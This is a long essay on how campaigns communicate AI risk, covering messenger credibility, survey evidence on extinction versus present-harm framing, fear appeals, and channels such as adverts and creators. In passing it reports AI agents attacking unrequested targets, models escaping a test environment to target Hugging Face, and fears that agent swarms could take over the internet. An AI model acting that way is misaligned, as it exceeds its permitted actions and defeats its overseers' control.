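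Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but worried about what competition would make it do later. His testimony was therefore about his colleagues' beliefs and the pressure they were under, and he did not accuse Anthropic of any specific wrongdoing.

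Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly supported Coxon while keeping his job. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. According to NDTV, he also said that the risk from present models was low, and a campaign quoting him should include that qualification. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Newport found such replies from people still at the company more shocking than the resignation.

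On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet. His plan had three steps:

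1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models, and he thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them.

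*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their positions differed. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too, and said the next day that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent auditors but insisted that a handful of companies must not control AI. Others, including the investor David Sacks, questioned Amodei's motives.

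### Confession or advertisement

People usually have a reason to keep quiet about the dangers of their own work, so a warning from them carries extra weight. In January, Amodei even wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). But anyone who says that a product might soon take over the internet is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Even if Amodei's concern was genuine, Karpf did not want him to set the pace.

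Critics have two suspicions about executives who warn of AI risk. One is hype, meaning that executives exaggerate the danger to make their products sound impressive. The other is regulatory capture, meaning that they want rules that protect them from competitors. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reported that some critics argued Amodei's proposals would secure Anthropic's lead and hold back smaller companies. Each suspicion needs its own evidence, because an executive could fully believe a warning and still design the rules to suit the company.

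A warning should change a listener's mind more when the speaker would be much more likely to give it if the danger were real than if it weren't. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. If a chief executive would give a warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 50% of the time if it weren't, hearing it should raise the listener's estimate only to about 12%. If a researcher would resign in protest 20% of the time if the danger were real and 2% of the time if it weren't, the resignation should raise the estimate from 10% to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters how much a person gives up to deliver a warning.

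By that standard Coxon is a stronger witness than Amodei, though less strong than the calculation suggests. He gave up unvested shares, but he still gains if talk of all-powerful AI raises OpenAI's value. The 53% figure also holds only if the listener had picked out one researcher in advance. The AI companies employ thousands of people, and if each had a 2% chance of quitting over an imaginary danger, dozens would quit. His most useful claim is that executives sound calmer in public than in private. If true, it counts against the theory that they exaggerate the danger to sell their products.

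Amodei's case is mixed. Admitting evaluators places some burden on Anthropic, but the other two steps place little on it until competitors and governments agree to them. A limit on speed would constrain the leading company first, but it could also stop others from catching up. In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Zvi agreed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but added that at other times it doesn't.

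Arguments about motive also can't establish whether the danger is real, because a sincere person can be wrong. Coxon and Hubinger are good evidence that some of the people building AI fear it. Whether those fears are justified depends on technical arguments that other experts disagree about.

Ordinary Americans seem able to believe the warning without trusting the people who give it. In August, Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to handle AI responsibly. About 75% distrusted Amodei and about 70% distrusted Altman (unwire.hk, *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首*, 2026). Amodei's earlier warnings had evidently not earned him more trust than his rivals. Yet in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad (The Straits Times, *Three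 in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In the same poll, 69% had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown, and 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity.

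Distrust of AI companies may even help a campaign, since people who think an industry is reckless have a reason to want it regulated. In the Generation Lab poll, 40% wanted the federal government to make the rules and 36% preferred a body of independent experts. A campaign could therefore quote executives about the danger and have someone else make the policy demand. However, the research firm Engagious found that executives' warnings did not convince conservatives.

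### Messengers without technical expertise

Experts usually reach the public through journalists, who can make a warning more credible by checking it. Axios did this when it reported both the shares Coxon had given up and those he had kept, neither of which his post mentioned. But journalists depend on other people's expertise, and a dramatic resignation makes an easier story than a dispute over evaluation methods. An outlet's political reputation can also put off half the audience, although this mattered little for AI in Annenberg's latest survey, from 2025. People's media habits and ideology together explained about 7% of the variation in their views of AI scientists, compared with 49% for climate scientists in 2023.

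Online creators can resemble their audience in ways that AI scientists don't. People who have watched a creator talk about farming or parenting for years may trust that creator's judgement on other subjects. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck have this kind of standing with conservatives, which would make them poor messengers for most liberals. Creators can lose credibility if they get a technical point wrong or if viewers learn that a campaign paid for the video. A campaign can reduce these risks by having a scientist check the script and by telling viewers about the payment at the start.

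People who have suffered harm speak from experience. Bereaved parents are suing technology companies that they hold partly responsible for their children's deaths, and the parents' group Parents RISE! endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. These parents are well placed to argue for safety tests on chatbots or for making companies legally liable. They are less suited to a campaign against superintelligence, because their experience is of harm from existing products, while the campaign warns of human extinction, which no one has experienced. If organisers use a child's death to introduce a demand for a treaty with China, both the audience and the parents may feel manipulated. Parents who are suing also have a financial stake in the case, which the company's lawyers will point out.

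### Testing one messenger against another

Annenberg and Generation Lab asked people what they thought of possible messengers, and Reuters/Ipsos asked what they thought of a slowdown. None of these polls showed respondents the same warning from different sources, so a campaign can't tell from their results which messenger would change the most minds. It could find out with a survey experiment in which everyone reads the same text and only the speaker's name and description vary.

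Using real names would complicate such a test. If Hinton did better than Amodei, the reason might be his Nobel Prize, his age or his independence. Researchers could isolate the effect of speaking against one's interest by inventing a scientist and telling half the respondents that he gave up his shares before speaking and the other half that he kept them. They would explain the deception afterwards. They should ask separately about belief in the danger, trust in the speaker and support for a policy, since the polls above suggest that these can differ.

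A campaign would need about 31,000 respondents to detect differences of 3 percentage points among all six kinds of messenger and a group that reads no warning. That would cost around $48,000 at the price Noah Wilson paid for his pilot study.

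## Choosing what to say about extinction, present harms, fear and hope

The experts behind the best-known warnings fear that AI could kill everyone. Some campaigners want to open their message with this risk, because the experts believe it is real and because no smaller danger would justify a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Others would open with lost jobs or chatbots that harm children. They argue that people act on threats they can picture in their own lives, and that a movement built on those threats could later win rules that also reduce the risk of extinction.

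In testing parts of this dispute, some researchers asked people which messages they found most compelling, and others measured whether a message changed what people believed. A campaign that treats these measures as the same could drop a message that changes beliefs but that people rate as less compelling.

### Which messages people choose

The main evidence against leading with extinction comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who want campaigns to raise the salience of AI risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents chose the messages that would make them most and least likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential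 risk did worst.

The method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question shows four messages, and the respondent picks the best and the worst of the four. Everyone answered 15 questions and so saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, counting repeats. Spread over 18 messages, that is about 3.3 showings of each message per person, or roughly 3,500 across the whole sample. In its simplest form, a message's score is

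(times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

If people saw a message 3,500 times, chose it as best 1,200 times and chose it as worst 500 times, it would score 0.2.

Forced choices are harder to inflate than ratings because respondents cannot call every message compelling. However, they produce only a ranking. Respondents pick one best and one worst message in every question, so the scores average zero whether they love all 18 messages or find them all dull. The extinction messages came last, which means that respondents found them less compelling than the others. Trippenbach and colleagues could not tell whether those messages still changed many minds, or whether the jobs messages changed any, because they did not compare respondents' opinions with those of people who had seen no message.

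Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people often get wrong. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a trial in which people said that gentle, polite messages about climate change would motivate them. When the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people, urgent instructions and pictures of local floods worked better.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners, and they designed the test to find out what would mobilise people. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular line can lower a whole theme's score. This happened to mental health, where respondents disliked a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme would have scored about zero, in the middle of the range. The success of the jobs messages also calls for some caution, because people in the focus groups cared a great deal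 about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Still, extinction ranked last or second-to-last of the six themes with most demographic groups. Its best rank was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24.

A trial in March 2026 came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, reports the results. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index seems to set the most mobilising harm at 100, so the scores are not percentages of people who would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion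 that predicted action.

Extinction was the least mobilising theme in both the American and British results. The two sets of results point to different present harms to use instead, partly because Trippenbach and colleagues did not test a message about the environment. A campaign for a ban on superintelligence should be wary of copying the environmental message that did best in Britain, since a ban would not address environmental complaints.

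### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Other critics argue that warnings of extinction make people care less about harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring software. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, all Americans except for 1,500 in Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the writing style would not differ between groups. One group read five items about existential threats, another five about immediate harms, and a third five about AI's benefits, while a comparison group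 read nothing.

Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. Only the third study included all three ratings. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

If those headlines had distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. In the first study they rose by 0.18 points. The second study gave the critics some support, because people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so some would have looked true by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance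 (P = 0.051). It did not reappear in the third and largest study.

Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. They rated the impact of both about the same, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. A ten-point scale may be too short to capture the difference, or participants may not have taken the worst outcomes literally.

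The experiments showed participants headlines only once. They cannot show what years of coverage do, or whether officials and funders neglect present harms because they are focused on future ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same doubt about institutions. The argument that talk of extinction distracts institutions also has gaps. Some critics say such talk feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction.

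A campaign can therefore mention extinction without much risk of making its audience care less about deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi's results are not a reason to put extinction first, though, because a message that doesn't reduce concern about other harms can still fail to persuade anyone.

### What people object to in the extinction statement

In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, and 26% disagreed. The researchers then put the statement to a new sample, in which 31% disagreed, and asked people why. They sorted the answers of those who disagreed by theme, and some answers fitted more than one theme.

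| Reason for disagreeing | Share of dissenters who gave it |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

Many of the people who cited other priorities objected to the statement placing AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Placing it there shows how seriously the signatories take AI, but it also leads readers to compare AI with two dangers they can already easily imagine. As Rethink Priorities pointed out, people who reject the ranking may still want governments to reduce the risk from AI. A campaign could avoid this objection by describing the danger without ranking it.

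Climate change, which the statement omits, came up often. Younger respondents were more likely than older ones to cite other priorities (43% against 28%), although the researchers had not planned that comparison and wanted a larger study to confirm it. One reader of the survey thought the omission made the statement seem slightly right-wing. Another expected that including climate change would put off both conservatives and people on the left who would think the statement belittled it. An inexpensive experiment with two versions of the statement could settle whether adding climate change would help.

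Nearly a quarter of the dissenters did not believe that AI would cause extinction, though some of them still worried about lesser harms. Rethink Priorities suggested that campaigners may face a trade-off between describing the worst outcome and being believed. Warnings of "loss of control" or "catastrophe" might persuade people who dismiss warnings of "extinction".

Those who answered "not yet" seemed to think that if AI could not wipe out humanity in 2023, it did not need to be a priority that year. Campaigners can respond by explaining how long it takes to negotiate a treaty or build a regulator. More facts about what AI can do today would not help much, because these respondents were already judging AI by its abilities at the time.

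These percentages cover only dissenters. About 11% of the whole sample rejected the statement because other priorities mattered more. People also invent reasons for reactions they have already had, so the same people might still disagree even if a campaign answered every objection in the table.

### How fear appeals work

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, an influential account of how people respond to such messages. According to the model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat would be and whether it could happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message.

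People who find the threat frightening then consider what they could do about it. Those with high perceived efficacy, the belief that a proposed response would work and can be carried out, try to reduce the danger. Those with low perceived efficacy try to reduce their fear instead, perhaps by changing the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

The model suggests how a warning about extinction could fail even with people who believe it. A smoker who reads about lung cancer can stop smoking, whereas a nurse in Ohio who reads about superintelligence can't stop anyone from building it. Local campaigns against data centres avoid this problem because residents know who will make the decision and where to find them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts Pause AI's February march in London, which drew about 300 people, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania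 town that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The essay treats the contrast as evidence that extinction does not mobilise people. But signing is easier than marching, and the townspeople may have acted because they could win.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers, which covered 248 separate samples. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. The standardised effect size was d = 0.29, which means that the average person who saw a fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

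Fear appeals worked better when they included a statement about efficacy and when they asked for a single action instead of a repeated one. Both findings are encouraging for a campaign that asks people to sign something once. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, so frightening people without telling them how to respond does not usually drive them away. This counts against part of Witte's model.

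Campaigners should be careful about applying these results to AI. Much of the research is about health, where people protect themselves by following the advice. Someone who writes to a senator about superintelligence is protected only if many others write too and several governments then act.

### Fear and hope in messages about AI

Johanna Roniger tested fearful and hopeful messages about AI risk for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to join a comparison group. All three articles explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, either because people misused them or because they got out of control. One article dealt only with the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third began with fear and moved on to hope.

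The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, and the hopeful one raised it the least. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the frightening article gave the risk of extinction the highest rating, compared with 2% of the comparison group. But readers found that article less credible, which limited its effect.

The results for policy were different. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. Readers who thought regulation would be effective or who felt afraid were more likely to support it. Support for a six-month pause was highest among readers of the frightening article, and readers who felt hopeful were less supportive.

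The split makes sense if the hopeful article reassured people. Someone who learns that researchers are making progress on safety has less reason to want them to stop. A campaign for a pause should therefore give people hope that a treaty would work without telling them that engineers have the problem under control. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) likewise advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm, which leave people with nothing to support.

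Roniger's evidence is stronger on risk perception than on efficacy. She could randomly assign the articles but not the belief that regulation works, and people who already favour regulation are probably more inclined to think it works. She also wrote only one article of each kind, so a quirk in the writing could explain some of the differences. She warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A better test would give everyone the same frightening article, with a paragraph on how an AI treaty could be enforced added to a random half of the copies.

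### Whether thoughts of death put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the failure of extinction messages. One is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI that rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. Another is that people engage more with information related to their own experience, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The third and most disputed is that people protect themselves from reminders of their own death. This explanation draws on terror management theory, the theory that such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and cling to their existing beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people will dismiss a message as blunt as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", though they concede they have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

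Their own results fit this theory badly. The messages about weapons of mass destruction also brought mass death to mind, yet they did moderately well and beat the extinction messages. Trippenbach and colleagues thought world events at the time had helped these messages. Web searches about AI and suicide rose sharply after news reports on the deaths of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine. A defender of the theory could reply that a stranger's death is less threatening than one's own, but that would not explain the results for the weapons messages.

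Experiments on AI messages also count against the theory. Hoes and Gilardi's existential headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, and Roniger's frightening article increased support for a pause. If people automatically rejected reminders of death, neither result should have occurred. The Many Labs 4 project also cast doubt on terror management theory itself. Its 21 laboratories repeated a classic experiment in which thinking about death was supposed to make Americans more defensive of their country, and found no such effect.

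Even if the theory were right, it would not predict that everyone rejects the warning. A person who has long distrusted technology companies could respond to a reminder of death by distrusting them more.

Remoteness and disbelief are probably better explanations than denial about death. The dissenters in Rethink Priorities' survey mostly said that other problems came first, that extinction would not happen or that AI was not dangerous yet. People in denial about death might give the same answers, so the survey cannot rule out denial. But a campaign can address remoteness and disbelief by giving people a reason to think the danger is real.

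### What a real incident added

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that a real event can be such a reason. Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to record their reaction to each part of a script as they listen. The script started with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for government action.

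In the July round, Engagious supported the passage on catastrophic risks with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the August round, the full story of the escaped OpenAI models had come out. They had targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect", and participants stopped treating the future risks as implausible scaremongering.

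The incident may not fully explain the better response. Engagious also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants had not believed about themselves, with one that AI is dehumanising. The new script included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which may have pre-empted that objection. Engagious did not report how many people took part, and focus groups are usually too small to measure an effect reliably. Both scripts opened with present problems, so the tests cannot show how an audience would respond to one that opened with extinction.

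Participants in the July round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for a crisis. A campaign that wants only these measures may not need to persuade anyone that AI could cause extinction. None of the six policies would ban superintelligence, so a campaign for a ban can't assume that a ban would be as popular with people who think catastrophe is unlikely.

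Doubts about efficacy also came up independently of any theory. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or governments to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. A warning that addresses neither doubt gives the audience no believable way to deal with the danger.

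### Stating the risk outright and the charge of concealment

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, wants people who fear extinction to say so. Its president, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in a 2025 essay that people respond better when a scientist plainly describes extinction as a sensible concern that many experts share than when the same scientist sounds embarrassed to mention it. He thinks the embarrassment leads listeners to conclude that the belief itself is embarrassing. Soares was drawing on his own conversations, and the message tests above can't confirm or refute his claim because respondents read short texts and didn't hear a speaker.

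People who share MIRI's view can also argue that the policy it wants, an agreement between governments to stop the development of superintelligence, would be an extreme response to a problem with chatbots. A parent who joins a campaign because of chatbots might want age checks, and might leave once Congress passes them. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that this could happen, but they hope that anger about particular harms will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for companies and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also help with catastrophic risks.

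That hope has some precedent. Instagram's algorithm showed harmful content to Molly Russell, a British girl, before her death. Her father's campaign then helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which covers much more than the content she saw. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* uses this story to argue for starting with narrow harms, but concedes that its least proven claim is that such laws overlap with the rules needed for the most advanced AI. For example, a test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would not reveal whether a more powerful system could escape human control.

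Extinction may also be the right message for some audiences even if it fails with the general public. The same essay credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with using the extinction risk to persuade more than 100 parliamentarians, from several parties, to back AI safety measures publicly. Politicians can act on the warning by introducing a bill or questioning a minister, so they have the efficacy that most voters lack. The total shows that some politicians will engage with the subject, but not how many would have agreed to a milder message.

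Campaigns that lead with other harms face a different accusation, that they are hiding their real concern. Critics can quote Engagious, which wrote of using people's present-day worries to "harness that credibility to introduce catastrophic risks". Suppose a father joins a campaign to protect teenagers from chatbots, and learns a year later that its organisers mainly want to ban superintelligence. Everything they told him may have been true, but he could reasonably feel that they had recruited him for something else. If he tells a reporter, the campaign's opponents will repeat it. The risk is greatest for a campaign that depends on the honesty of its experts, since Americans already have doubts about trusting AI scientists.

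A campaign can start with present harms and still be honest. Engagious' script covered jobs and then catastrophe in one sitting, so its audience heard both concerns before giving a view on the policies. Many campaigners also care about jobs and children for their own sake. The Pro-Human AI Declaration is harder to defend, because its drafters kept a prohibition on superintelligence but left out the word "extinction". They could answer that the members of a broad coalition have different reasons for wanting the prohibition, and that the Future of Life Institute has published its own reasons many times. But a union member who reads only the declaration would not learn why so many AI scientists want a ban.

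Campaigners can avoid most of this problem by putting present harms and extinction in the same message. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that mentioning extinction would not make readers care less about present harms. A leaflet could open with chatbots and children, describe the Hugging Face incident, and then say that many of the scientists who built this technology fear it could kill everyone. Some readers would stop there, but those who went on to join would know that the campaign is also about extinction.

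## Choosing how to reach people through press, advertising, video, books and events

Campaigns have to trade the number of people they reach against the time they get with each person. A television advert can reach millions of people for a minute at a time, while a public lecture gets an hour with only the people who attend. Channels also differ in cost and in whom the audience has to trust.

| Channel | Reach | Time with each person | Main cost to the campaign | Whom the audience has to trust |
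|---|---|---|---|---|
| News coverage | The outlet's audience | A few minutes | Staff time | The outlet and the expert |
| Paid advertising | As many people as the budget allows | Up to a minute or so per view | Airtime | The campaign |
| Online creators | Thousands to millions per video | Often 5 to 30 minutes | Production or sponsorship | The creator |
| Books | Mostly people interested already | Several hours | The author's time | The author |
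| Live events | A roomful | About an hour | The venue and the speaker's time | The speaker and the host |

### News articles and short videos

News coverage costs a campaign little and lends it the outlet's credibility, but the campaign does not control the story.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven news items about AI on 350 Americans recruited through Prolific. Each group of 50 read or watched one item. Before and after, participants listed what they thought were the three most likely causes of human extinction (a question from the Observatory's awareness series), estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The Observatory counted participants as more aware if they added AI to their list or moved it up.

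| Item | Share who became more aware | Rise in average estimated chance of extinction | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI from going rogue | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on a pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
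| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

The seventh item, another Time essay, raised the estimated chance of extinction by only about 4 points. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets work better, since more than 80% of participants had some trust in the Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox groups. But the groups also saw different stories. On CNN, Russell argued for a pause, while the Fox video covered the White House's response to concerns about AI. A fairer test would show everyone the same report and change only the name of the outlet.

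Groups of 50 are also too small to rank the seven items. The best and worst groups differed by about 22 points in awareness, but they would typically have differed by about 19 points by chance if all the items had worked equally well.

An earlier round, in December 2022, had ten groups of 50 people in the United States and the Netherlands. The items included a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, a warning from Elon Musk and news clips about Stephen Hawking. The share of people who became more aware ranged from 26% to 64% across the groups, and the average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimates more than articles did.

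Across both rounds, longer articles tended to raise awareness more than shorter ones, though a Washington Post article did much worse than a Salon article of similar length. Length mattered less for videos. These results don't show that a campaign should make everything longer, because Prolific, unlike YouTube, pays people to reach the end.

This evidence is early because both rounds were pre-post studies without a comparison group, and part of the rise could come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The tests suggest that people can pick up the idea of extinction from a short news item. The Observatory did not test whether they still believed it a month later and left that to future research.

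### Paid advertising

Campaigns that buy adverts choose the words, the timing and the audience. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched Protect What's Human, an $8 million campaign in the United States. Combs described two of its 60-second adverts in *'Protect what's human'*. In one, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with real friends, teachers and first dates, and says that machines cannot raise children. The other includes the line "our hands built America" and ends with the text "Protect what's human, regulate AI." Megan Garcia, a prominent supporter of the campaign, sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, and later settled.

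The lines that Combs quoted mention neither extinction nor superintelligence. They fit the evidence that people respond to messages about jobs and children. But "regulate AI" could mean anything from age checks to a worldwide ban, so a viewer can agree with the advert without agreeing to the institute's main demand.

The adverts targeted voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. The institute said it chose these states because AI was already affecting their economies. All five also elected a senator that November.

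Both reports date from the campaign's first weeks and don't measure its effect, which would also be difficult to do afterwards. If the institute picked states where AI was already causing economic trouble, opinion there might have turned against AI faster than elsewhere even without the adverts. Voters also saw adverts from AI companies. Marketing Brew's *Amid growing AI distrust, humanity takes a front seat in advertising* describes a 90-second advert in which Anthropic asks "Can AI be trusted?" before turning more hopeful, and a Meta advert called "The Future is For Everyone". Etsy and TD Bank ran adverts praising the human touch at around the same time, so some viewers may have remembered a warm advert about humanity but not who paid for it.

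### What a changed opinion might cost

A rough calculation shows what $8 million of advertising would have to achieve to be good value. All the inputs after the budget are assumptions, and none comes from the institute's results:

1. A thousand views cost $25, so $8 million buys 320 million views.
2. Each person sees the adverts ten times, so they reach 32 million people.
3. The adverts cause a lasting 1-point rise in support, which is 320,000 people.

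Dividing $8 million by 320,000 gives $25 per changed opinion. The same answer comes from

price per view × views per person / share who change their minds = $0.025 × 10 / 0.01 = $25

The formula does not include the budget, so on these assumptions a campaign with twice the money changes twice as many opinions at the same cost per opinion, until it has reached everyone. That limit matters here because the five states have only about 30 million residents, including children. If the whole budget went to their roughly 24 million adults, each would see the adverts about 13 times, and a 1-point shift would cost about $33 per changed opinion.

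The size of the shift matters most, and it is also the input that campaigners know least about.

| Assumption | Changed opinions | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting 1-point shift | 320,000 | $25 |
| A 1-point shift that fades by half | 160,000 | $50 |
| A lasting 3-point shift | 960,000 | about $8 |
| A lasting shift of a tenth of a point | 32,000 | $250 |

If the shift in opinion disappeared before Congress voted, no price per changed opinion would be justified. A changed opinion is also worth less to a campaign than a changed vote or a phone call, and the calculation doesn't include votes or calls.

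The organisers could have run a regional trial to replace the third assumption with a measurement. Detecting a 1-point shift would take at least 78,000 respondents. At the price Noah Wilson paid on Prolific, that many would cost about $123,000, or 1.5% of the budget, though finding them in the right places would probably cost more.

### Online creators

Creators already have an audience that chose to listen to them. On 3 October 2026, a group of them launched the Team Human campaign with support from the Center for AI Safety. More than 60 creators lead the campaign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, including Mark Rober, who makes science videos, and the animation channel Kurzgesagt. Many published videos about their concerns and asked viewers to sign a two-sentence statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

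The petition page, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers. Diario TI (2026) pointed out that this isn't a count of unique people or signatures, and that subscribers don't endorse the campaign just because a creator does. Someone who follows six of the channels is counted six times. Rober alone accounts for 83 million subscriptions, over a quarter of the total. Many subscribers will not have seen a video about the campaign, and some are too young to vote.

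The Center for AI Safety's press release of 8 October included the number of subscriptions but not signatures, so outsiders can't tell how well the creators persuaded their audiences to sign. If one subscription in a thousand had led to a signature, Team Human would have 300,000 signatures, slightly fewer than the 340,000 on Ekō's *The Human Statement*, a petition for human control of AI that has a target of a million.

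Team Human says it did not pay creators to join. Diario TI reported that the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors some creators' videos on AI safety, which the creators must label as sponsored. Both statements can be true, but a viewer who learns that the organisation collecting the signatures also pays for videos may not care whether the payment was for joining the campaign or for making a video.

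Creators also signed for different reasons, and not necessarily out of concern about superintelligence. On Team Human's page, the maker of Joseph's Machines cites the AI models that escaped their test environment in July, Jenny Hoyos cites misinformation, and Lindsay Nikole wants to protect the environment.

### How much attention a dollar buys

Abramovitch and Chen tried to put a price on AI safety videos. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), they collected viewing figures and costs from YouTube channels and podcasts and combined them in a formula:

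quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

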